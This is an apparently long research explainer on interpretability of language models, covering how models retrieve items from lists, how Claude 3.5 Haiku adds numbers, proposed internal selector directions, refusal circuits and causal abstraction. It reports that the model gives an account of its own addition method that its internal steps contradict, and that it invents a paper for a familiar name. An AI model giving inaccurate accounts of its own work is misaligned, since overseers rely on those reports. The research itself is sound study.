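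Blocking attention gave further evidence that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms are different. On questions that depended on the reflexive mechanism, accuracy fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. On questions that depended on the lexical mechanism, accuracy was still 90% when they stopped the word in the question from attending to any of the listed items. At that stage, the lexical mechanism uses only the word itself, while the reflexive mechanism has to retrieve a pointer.

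### Lists of twenty

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when the patch pointed to the first or last group. When the patch pointed to a middle group, the mechanism accounted for only about 20% of answers, counting only those from exactly that group. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, such as the ninth or eleventh when the patch indicated the tenth, so the model still represented position approximately.

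The lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more in the middle of the list, and their balance depended on which item in a group the question was about. Most of the tasks had three items per group, as in "John performed rock music on the piano". Questions about the first item relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism, questions about the last item mainly on the lexical one, and questions about the middle item on both.

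This pattern appeared in nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine models on two tasks and two of the models on all ten tasks, which included finding objects in boxes and looking up entries in a Python dictionary. Varying the wording from group to group made little difference.

To separate the effect of the number of groups from that of prompt length, they also padded shorter lists to the length of a list of 20 with filler sentences such as "this is a known fact". The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of groups mattered more than the length.

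In Gemma 2 2B, the results stayed stable even when filler made the prompt ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, while the positional one gained some influence but became less precise. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no usable information about position in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

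### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the logit of each candidate answer. For the item in group *i*, it is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

where *i*<sub>P</sub>, *i*<sub>L</sub> and *i*<sub>R</sub> are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to.

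The positional term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centered on group *i*<sub>P</sub>. It raises the logit of that group's item most and those of its neighbors somewhat less. The single weight *w*<sub>pos</sub> sets its overall size, and σ sets its width. The width depends on the position in the list through

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

where *n* is the number of groups and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. In the fitted formula, the curve is narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower again toward the end.

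The lexical and reflexive terms are *one-hot*, meaning each raises the logit of only one item. The symbol **1**{*i* = *i*<sub>L</sub>} equals 1 for the group that the lexical mechanism points to and 0 for all others. Each term's weight also depends on which group it points to.

For each of the 8,000 combinations of *i*<sub>P</sub>, *i*<sub>L</sub> and *i*<sub>R</sub>, the researchers patched Gemma 2 2B 150 times and averaged the probabilities. They fitted the formula's weights on 70% of the combinations and tested them on held-out combinations. The table shows how closely several versions of the formula matched the model on the music task, on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities.

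| Version | First item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On average, the full formula scored 0.95, exact position alone scored 0.44, and the uniform guess scored 0.5. Position alone did worse than the uniform guess because it put all the probability on one item, which was often the wrong one. The blur also matters, since keeping all three terms but replacing the bell curve with a single exact position lowered the score to about 0.85.

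The score measures agreement with averages over many prompts, so it doesn't show that the formula predicts individual answers this well. The formula also describes patched runs, where the mechanisms point to different items, but in ordinary use the mechanisms usually agree.

### Nothing has to switch off

The winner can change even when the weights stay fixed, as in the invented Markov-chain example. Another invented example has a list of 20 groups, with weights of 10 for the positional mechanism, 5 for the lexical one and 4 for the reflexive one. The lexical mechanism points to group 18 and the reflexive one to group 20. The positional mechanism points to group 1 with a width of 0.5 in one case, and to group 10 with a width of 3 in the other.

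| Positional mechanism points to | Positional answer | Lexical answer | Reflexive answer | All other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 93% | 5% | 2% | under 1% |
| Group 10 | 2% | 63% | 22% | 13% |

The positional mechanism adds a similar total to the logits in both rows, about 9 in the first and 10 in the second. In the first row almost all of it goes to one item, but in the second it is spread over many items, so none gets enough to be chosen. By contrast, a familiar name suppresses the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

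The mechanisms in the real model affect one another somewhat. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that when the lexical and positional mechanisms pointed to nearby groups, the lexical contribution became stronger and the positional one weaker. When the groups were far apart, neither mechanism affected the other. The lexical contribution weakened when the reflexive mechanism pointed to a nearby group.

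The formula has no terms for this boosting and suppression. It can reproduce part of the boost, because a lexical peak under the bell curve gets both contributions, but it can't represent one mechanism weakening another. It still fits well, so these interactions are probably modest on average.

The researchers also tested what happens when a pointer fails. If the name or food that the lexical or reflexive mechanism needed was missing from the original list, the model relied on position alone, and its answers scattered around the indicated group. The positional contribution was already present, and no other contribution exceeded it once the pointer failed, so explaining this result doesn't require a separate mechanism that detects the failure and switches to position.

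### The mixture depends on the model's design

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same patching test on 22 models from eight families. Thirteen of the models used RoPE (rotary position embedding), a common way of giving attention heads information about word order, in every attention layer. The other nine were hybrids that vary this information between layers, and some leave it out of certain layers.

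The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in every RoPE model, while the lexical or reflexive mechanism was the most common in every hybrid model. Among answers that matched one of the mechanisms, the share that matched the positional one ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

These models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra compared small models that differed only in their attention design. Removing RoPE from the layers that can attend to the whole text roughly halved the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones. Restricting half of the layers to nearby text, while keeping RoPE everywhere, did not have this effect. In the models without RoPE in the whole-text layers, the accuracy of reading an item's place in the list from the residual stream also fell from 95% to 83%. The accuracy of reading which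 object was in which box stayed at about 99%.

The two designs made different errors. In one test, the model had to find the value stored under one of four keys, each made of four words. When the keys shared two words, the RoPE model was right 85% of the time and the hybrid 57%. On a task where the model had to return several values but did not have to reject similar keys, the RoPE model scored 35% and the hybrid 81%. These results fit the idea that a model relying more on the words themselves confuses similar words more easily. They don't test it directly, because nobody changed the balance of mechanisms within a single trained model.

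The mixture may also change with the prompt. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar blurred effect of position when a prompt describes removing an object from one of several boxes, but the blur mostly disappeared when the prompt began with two solved examples.

### Adding 36 and 59

Each mechanism in the food list can find the whole answer, but mechanisms can also supply different parts of an answer. Lindsey and colleagues used an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the internal steps that lead from a prompt to an answer, to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=".

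Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so the researchers first trained a *replacement model* that imitates Claude's MLPs using 30 million artificial units called *features*. Few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature strengthened or weakened the others and the final logits. They discarded the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. To identify the features used in addition, they recorded when each was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

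The graph for 36 + 59 has two main pathways. One estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 contributes to another for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that combination, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

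Together, the two results determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Neither is enough alone, since a sum near 92 could be 91 or 94, and a sum ending in 5 could be 15 or 65. Both pathways raise the logit of 95, much as the landmark and the word "country" both raised the logit of "Italy" in Pythia.

Interventions support this account. When the same team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the same tens digit as before but the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. The pattern was not perfect. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, but 6 + 6 ends in 2.

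The model uses the same lookup feature outside arithmetic problems. The feature is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph showed the same parallel pathways, with no sign of this method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had to develop its own way to add. A model's description of its method is therefore weak evidence about which mechanism it used.

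### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer as the original model by different steps. The replacement is also imperfect, so the researchers fill the gaps between the two models with "error nodes", which make the totals correct but have no interpretation. They treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by intervening in the original model.

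Attribution graphs also take the attention patterns from the original model as given. A graph for the food list could show that the model copied "tea", but not why an attention head attended to "tea", which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms explain. Patching is therefore better suited to the food list task, while attribution graphs work better for addition, where most of the interesting steps happen in the MLPs.

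Constructing an explanation also takes judgment and time. According to Anthropic, understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the grouping and labeling of features. On about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of 1,885 groups got a label naming an arithmetic mechanism. Most labels named digits or other symbols in the prompt. The two pathways may still have been present, since the labels may have been too coarse to show them. But the result does mean that the clear picture for 36 + 59 depends partly on how people grouped the features.

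### Do other models add this way?

The last-digit pathway is not just an artifact of the replacement model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the same steps in the ordinary MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without a replacement model. For each possible last digit, they found at least one neuron whose contribution distinguished sums ending in that digit from other sums with at least 90% reliability, where guessing would give 50%. As a check, they also looked for neurons that tracked the sum's remainder after dividing by numbers from 2 to 9, and found almost none apart from one for odd and even sums and another for multiples of 5.

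The evidence for a separate size pathway is less clear. Arora and colleagues found neurons associated with each tens digit, but these neurons were noisier and, the researchers suggest, may be estimating the whole sum. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) instead describes largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, working in parallel. Changing the activity of the units group changed only the units digit of the answer.

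For sums below 100, it is hard to tell whether a neuron tracks size or the tens digit, because one that responds to sums in the nineties does both. Larger sums can separate the two. *ADAG* (2026) automatically grouped the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses for 18 + 24. One group, labeled "sums near 42", was active for sums around 40 and also around 140, as expected of a mechanism for the tens digit but not of an estimate of size. Another group responded to even sums, so the model probably uses more than two rules.

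Computing each digit independently can't be the full explanation, however. The tens digit of 36 + 59 is 9 rather than 8 only because 6 + 9 is more than 10, so the mechanism that produces the tens digit needs some information about the last digits or the size of the sum. The later work supports the broader finding that models add by combining several partial results, but it doesn't settle whether Claude's split into size and last digit is common or whether other models mostly work digit by digit.

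### Which mechanism was responsible?

The last-digit pathway and the size pathway both contribute to the answer for 36 + 59. The last-digit pathway explains why the answer is 95 rather than 94, and the size pathway explains why it is 95 rather than 65. Removing either pathway can change the answer, so neither controls it alone.

The food list is harder because the mechanisms normally agree. In the invented example with 20 groups, if all three mechanisms point to group 10, the model gives the right item a probability of 99.9%. Removing the lexical term lowers this to 86%, removing the reflexive term lowers it to 94%, and removing the positional term barely changes it. The answer stays the same each time, so this is another case of overdetermination. With both the lexical and reflexive terms removed, the right item is still the most likely, but at only 10%, compared with 9.5% for each of its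 two neighbors.

For a blended answer, it is therefore more informative to ask how far each mechanism raised the answer above the alternatives, and how much would have to change before an alternative replaced it. Both depend on which alternative is considered. The positional mechanism does a lot to separate group 10 from group 1, but almost nothing to separate it from group 9.

When Enouen and Galhotra report a positional share of 65% for a model, the answer matched the positional prediction in 65% of the patched runs they could assign to one of the three mechanisms. This doesn't mean that position supplied 65% of each answer, because a model that used one mechanism per prompt and switched between prompts could produce the same percentage as one that always blended all three. The errors help distinguish these possibilities. If a model switched between mechanisms that each pointed to an exact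 item, its answers would match one of them, but the models in these experiments often chose an item near the indicated position that none of the three pointed to exactly.

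## Is there a signal inside the model that selects the mechanism?

When a model finds an item in a list, the mechanism that controls its answer can change even though nothing in the network selects it. In other cases, an internal signal called a *selector* may determine which mechanism controls the answer. If so, a developer could monitor or adjust that one signal, which would be much easier than tracing every mechanism.

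### What would count as a selector

A selector signal has to be present before the mechanisms act, because a signal that appears afterward may only record which one determined the output. It also has to predict which mechanism will determine the output, preferably on inputs where the mechanisms give different answers. Finally, changing the signal has to change which mechanism determines the output while leaving the mechanisms intact.

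An intervention that changes the answer to one prompt may not have selected the mechanism. In the iPhone prompt, adding a direction for "Apple" to the residual stream could change the answer from "Google" to "Apple" by supplying the answer rather than selecting recall. Making the same change on many prompts is more informative. If one fixed change turns "Google" into "Apple" in one prompt and "London" into "Warsaw" in another, the change can't contain the answers, so an intact recall mechanism must have supplied them.

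In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found a signal that comes close to meeting these requirements. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow an instruction to answer either from memory or from a false statement in the prompt. Patching attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 switched the model between the two, but the prompt's answer became readable only after about layer 24. They then removed the instruction and set the residual stream's value along one direction in layer 16 to either 6 or −6 for every question. On 83% of questions, the model gave the remembered answer at one value and the prompt's answer at the other, compared with 95% when it had the instruction. The same direction also worked in the model without this fine-tuning, scoring 73%.

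This is good evidence that a language model can contain a selector. But the researchers found it by telling the model which source to use, so the selector may not be what decides between conflicting sources when a prompt gives no instruction.

### A direction between reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, proposed a selector for a broader choice, between working out an answer and remembering one. They collected questions that call for reasoning, such as a calculation, and questions that call for memory, such as the capital of the USA. At each layer *l*, they averaged the residual stream at the last token of the question over each group, then subtracted one average from the other:

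$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{x \in D_R} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_M|}\sum_{x \in D_M} h^{(l)}(x)$$

Here *D*<sub>R</sub> is the set of reasoning questions, *D*<sub>M</sub> is the set of memory questions, and *h* is the residual stream. If the stream had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) for reasoning and (1, 2) for memory, the direction *r* would be (2, −1).

The reasoning group contained GSM8K (grade-school math problems), a multilingual version of GSM8K, and part of MMLU-Pro (a difficult multiple-choice exam). The memory group contained PopQA (factual questions), the humanities part of a Chinese exam, and the rest of MMLU-Pro. The researchers divided MMLU-Pro by having GPT-4o score each question from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning).

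The researchers tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning. In all eight versions, the two groups mostly fell on opposite sides of the direction, especially in the middle layers. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score. Programming problems, which they expected to need both reasoning and memory, fell near the boundary.

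The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of *r* to the residual stream in one layer, at every token of the question. They used a positive multiple for reasoning questions and a negative one for memory questions. The table shows percent accuracy before and after steering on four of the six datasets.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
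| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

Gains were largest on MMLU-Pro and ranged from 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points on GSM8K and PopQA. The direction therefore affects performance, but higher accuracy doesn't show that the model changed mechanisms, because it might have used the same one more effectively.

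### Task type or mechanism?

The two groups contain different questions, so the direction may only mark the type of task. GPT-4o's scoring instructions strengthen this objection because the score describes the question, while a selector has to predict what the model does with it. The instructions add 0.5 if the question contains numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation step, and subtract 0.4 if the answer appears word for word in science textbooks. A question with a number and one calculation step therefore starts at 0.8, even if the model has memorized the answer.

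Steering could then work much like telling the model to expect a math problem. The researchers also chose the steering's sign based on the type of dataset, so they gave the model information about the task that it might not have had otherwise.

The same direction separates the groups across subjects, languages and question formats, so it can't depend on a single format or language. Stronger evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers and other details. Steering toward memory lowered accuracy more on these variants than on GSM8K, and a very small push toward memory slightly raised accuracy on GSM8K. Both sets consist of math word problems, so the type of task doesn't easily explain the difference. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K during training and could answer some of it from memory.

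The variants could also serve as conflict inputs. If recalling the original problem's answer would give 12 and calculating the variant's answer would give 15, steering toward memory should specifically increase the number of 12s. The researchers reported accuracy, which falls both when a model recalls the old answer and when it miscalculates.

They also looked at 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 8B answered wrong and that fell on the opposite side of the direction from GPT-4o's label. Steering them to the side that matched the label raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questions were chosen for their wrong answers, so accuracy could only rise. Random guessing would also get about 10% right, since MMLU-Pro questions have ten options.

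A marker of task type could still be a selector if later parts of the network respond to it by strengthening either recall or calculation. Finding those parts would answer the objection more directly than further accuracy tests. The timing would also need checking, because the researchers measured the direction at the end of the question, but a model can begin retrieving facts at earlier tokens, such as the subject's name.

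### Does the direction survive further training?

Even a real selector would be hard to use if it moved whenever developers updated the model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) relied on the direction staying in place during *reinforcement learning*, where a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. They computed the direction once, before training, and used it to raise the reward for novel solutions on the reasoning side and lower it for solutions on the memory side that were far from the reasoning ones.

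Their method penalized predictions that moved too far from the original model's, and they expected this to preserve the arrangement of the residual stream. But the penalty applies to the model's outputs, so the internal directions could still change.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a public version of it trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, using 200 math problems and 200 factual questions. In an initial comparison, length alone distinguished the math problems from the factual questions with about 96.5% accuracy, so Nabi matched the two groups by length, which lowered that accuracy to about 65%.

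Before reinforcement learning, a classifier using one direction in the best layer labeled 99.75% of the questions correctly, as many as a classifier using all 1,024 numbers in the residual stream. After reinforcement learning, the best accuracy was still 99.5%, but the direction separating the groups had changed. *Cosine similarity* is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Between the old and new directions, it averaged 0.45 across the 28 layers, with a low of 0.17 near layer 15.

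The results therefore still support the claim that one direction can separate these questions, but that direction changes with training. The old direction may still help separate them in the trained model. The gap between the two groups' averages along the old direction equals the gap along the new one multiplied by the cosine similarity between the two directions, so about 45% of the gap would remain in a typical layer. This may not be enough to separate the groups if the questions within each group vary widely, and Nabi tested each direction only in the model it came from.

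Rotation also doesn't rule out a selector, because training could have moved the signal and adjusted the parts that read it to match. Nabi made no interventions and does not claim that the model's reasoning mechanism changed. The result comes from one small model and one trained version of it, so the amount of rotation may differ in other models or training runs.

With Xia and colleagues' method, Qwen3-1.7B solved 68.5% of MATH500 problems on a single attempt, compared with 64.6% after the same reinforcement learning without the direction. A direction can apparently be useful in training without staying fixed, though nobody measured how far it rotated in that experiment.

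Of Nabi's results, a control test most weakens the case for a selector. A classifier that used only word frequencies, with no access to the model, got 96% of the questions right. The nearly perfect separation inside the model could therefore largely reflect the difference in vocabulary between math problems and factual questions.

### Declining to answer by default

The outcomes are easier to tell apart in the default refusal that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport a person plays, the model either names a sport or, if the person's name is unfamiliar, says that it can't.

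The default seems to come from training the model as a chat assistant. Outside the chat format, the model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Within a chat, features that respond to almost any user-assistant conversation activate the "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. A separate pathway still promotes naming a sport, but for Batkin the push toward an apology is stronger. The model therefore uses both a gate and a sum. Name recognition changes the strength of the push toward an apology, and the model then adds that push to the others.

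In the earlier Batkin experiment, the model named a random sport, as we would expect if the "known answer" features suppress the refusal without supplying a fact. The reverse intervention, weakening these features in the prompt about Michael Jordan, was less successful. The model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The same mechanism can explain some invented answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

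The "known answer" features were inactive for the name of Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, and the model said it could not confidently name one of his papers. Activating the features made it invent a paper. The two examples suggest that these features partly track whether a name is familiar, which is an unreliable guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about the person.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes similar signals in other language models. They appear at the last token of a name, before the model begins its answer. The paper reports that steering along the directions of these signals can make a model decline questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

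These signals look more like a selector than the reasoning direction does, because they appear early and changing them can switch a model between answering and declining. But for Claude, the evidence comes from strong interventions on a handful of prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

### More than name recognition

Later work showed that other signals affect the same refusal pathway. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary results in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing a preschool student, answered that it didn't know the square root of 27. Without that role, it gave the correct answer.

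The preschooler role activated features for young children, which strengthened the "unknown answer" pathway. A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also affected the pathway. This feature was active when the model answered as a graduate student too, so it was not enough to cause a refusal by itself. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answered as a preschooler, and activating it made a refusal more likely. The pathway therefore combines information about the role, the problem's difficulty and what the model knows.

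*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) provides evidence that not knowing doesn't always produce the same internal signal. The paper compared false answers that drew on what the model knew about the subject (connected errors) with false answers that didn't (unconnected errors). If both kinds produced the same signal, a model trained to decline questions that led to one should also learn to decline questions that led to the other. Models trained to decline questions that led to unconnected errors declined only 28% of those that led to connected errors. Training directly on connected errors raised this to just 33% on new examples. The paper proposes that the internal states behind connected errors vary too much from subject to subject for the model to learn a common pattern. This fits the Karpathy example, where the model recognized the subject but lacked the requested fact.

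### When the push to decline comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a different arrangement in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definitive answer, and questions whose accompanying text lacked the necessary information. Just before the model's first word, they measured

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{decline}}$$

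where *z*<sub>answer</sub> is the highest logit among tokens that could begin an answer, and *z*<sub>decline</sub> is the highest among tokens that typically begin a statement such as "I don't know". A positive value favors answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a value of 3.25, which made the best answering token about 26 times as likely as the best declining token. On average, the models favored answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

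The researchers identified a small group of attention heads and MLPs, typically about 5% of the total, that affected whether the model answered or declined. Those that favored answering tended to act earlier than those that favored declining. In the first 80% of the layers, contributions pushed toward an answer even on questions the model went on to decline. The later push toward declining was often too weak to reverse the earlier push toward answering.

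Moderately amplifying the parts of the model that favored declining to answer lowered the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of mistaken refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even multiplying their output by 1,000 did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions, whereas a tenfold increase in the output of the parts that favored answering nearly eliminated mistaken refusals.

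The choice in these models seems to come more from adding up unequal contributions than from an effective selector. A small classifier trained on the separate contributions was right about whether to answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own preference. The contributions therefore contained information that was lost when the models added them together.

The contrast with Claude's default refusal may come from differences between the models or between the questions. Recognizing a name helps little when the name is familiar but the question has no answer. The method also matters. Nguyen and colleagues measured direct contributions to the final logits, which would not reveal whether an earlier signal had weakened one of the contributors.

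Refusal-related signals can weaken the mechanism that answers a question before its output reaches the final sum. In an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a model answered every question correctly on a multiple-choice test, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added harmful intent to the questions. Features that detect harm interacted with refusal features to reduce the model's attention to the correct option.

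## How can one tell which mechanism produced a given answer?

Removing mechanisms one at a time can show which of them controls an answer, but only if the researcher knows which parts of the network belong to each. The usual way to find these parts is to score how much each connection contributes to the answer on many examples of a task, average the scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. This produces one circuit per task, even if the model solves different examples in different ways.

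### How averaging merges two mechanisms

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 50 prompts through connection A and 50 others through connection B. Each connection scores 10 on the prompts that use it and 0 on the others, so both average 5. If the researcher keeps every connection with an average above 3, the circuit contains both A and B, although no prompt uses both. If only 10 of the 100 prompts use B, its average drops to 1. The researcher then leaves B out of the circuit, although B controls a tenth of the answers.

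Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) created such a merger on purpose in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a dataset in which half the prompts were sums and half asked which object was in a particular box. They kept the top 5% of connections and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer survived. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches a model with the whole circuit ablated.

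| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on sums | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for sums and boxes do poorly on each other's task, but the circuit from the mixed dataset does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for sums, 55% only in the one for boxes, and 2% in neither. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

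A model can handle prompts for the same task in different ways. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing active sentences to passive ones, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models, circuits worked in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that object but only 0.27 on the eighth, which fits the earlier finding that the mixture of retrieval mechanisms depends on position.

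The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms. A circuit's failure in only one direction may mean that the harder variant needs everything the easier one does, plus something more.

Researchers can also trace a circuit for each prompt separately. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) did this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* for unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John had lunch, and John passed the salt to", where the right ending is "Mary". For each attention head, they identified the earlier outputs that caused it to attend where it did. The resulting circuits formed clear clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M on smaller changes in wording. When they translated the prompts, the models used many of the same parts in each language. But the signals between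 those parts often differed, so a list of parts can miss a difference in what they compute.

### Testing an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* tests both a proposed algorithm and its location in the network. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each step corresponds to something inside the network, and changing a step has the same effect as changing its counterpart. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this definition into an experiment using interchange interventions, another name for activation patching.

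Suppose a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. One candidate algorithm adds *x* and *y* first, then adds *z*. The researcher picks a place where the network might store *x* + *y*, runs the network on 1, 2, 3, and replaces the value at that place with the value from a run on 4, 6, 9. If the place stores *x* + *y*, the network should now answer 4 + 6 + 3 = 13. If it stores something else, the answer should be different.

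| What the patched place stores | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| *x* alone | 9 |
| *y* alone | 10 |
| *z* alone | 12 |
| *x* + *y* | 13 |
| *x* + *z* | 15 |
| *y* + *z* | 16 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 19 |

Like conflict inputs, the numbers need to be chosen so that competing hypotheses predict different answers. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method by patching from 4, 5, 6 instead, where the predicted answer is 12 if the network stores *x* + *y*. The answer would also be 12 if it stored *x* + *z* or *y* + *z*.

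*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\{N_s(b) = A_s(b)\}$$

Here *D* is a set of input pairs. *N*<sub>s</sub>(*b*) is the network's answer to input *b* after the researcher inserts the internal value from input *s*, and *A*<sub>s</sub>(*b*) is the algorithm's answer after the same swap. The symbol **1** equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't.

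Swapping part of a network's activity for its activity on another input gives stronger evidence than a *probe* does. A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activity. Geiger and colleagues constructed a small network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. Swapping the activity at that place would leave the answer unchanged.

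A network may spread one value over many neurons, so researchers usually look for a set of directions in the residual stream instead of single neurons. *Distributed alignment search* adjusts these directions until swapping the values along them has the predicted effect as often as possible. The search has to be limited to simple mappings, such as linear ones, because high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) under sufficiently complex mappings doesn't show that the network carries out the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that such mappings can reach near-perfect IIA even in models that can't do the task.

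### Combining partial explanations

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) between chance and 100% is hard to interpret, because a candidate algorithm that fits some inputs perfectly can get the same score as one that fits every input loosely. For example, if a candidate fits 80% of inputs perfectly and a swap works only when both inputs are among them, the IIA is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried to separate these cases in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then tested each layer for every candidate in the table above except the first.

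Up to layer 4, the researchers could locate each number separately. By layer 11, only the total matched the results of the swaps. In the layers between, each single number and partial sum matched some results but not others. The best match among the partial sums was *x* + *y*, probably because each position in GPT-2 has access only to the text up to that point, so the model can combine *x* and *y* before it reaches *z*.

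The total, a candidate that Pîslar and colleagues call the *trivial model*, fit perfectly in every layer. This shows only that the patched directions contain enough information to determine the answer, not how the model adds.

Their *combined model* assigns each input either to one of the informative candidates or to the trivial one, which leaves that input unexplained. They swapped values between every pair of inputs in both directions and recorded which results each candidate predicted correctly. For each candidate, they started with the inputs whose swaps it predicted best and added more until the average accuracy fell to a chosen minimum. They kept the candidate with the largest group, set its inputs aside, and repeated this with the rest.

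*Strength*, the share of inputs explained, trades off against faithfulness, measured by IIA. Leaving every input unexplained gives perfect faithfulness and zero strength. Assigning every input to *x* + *y* gives full strength, but many swaps then fail.

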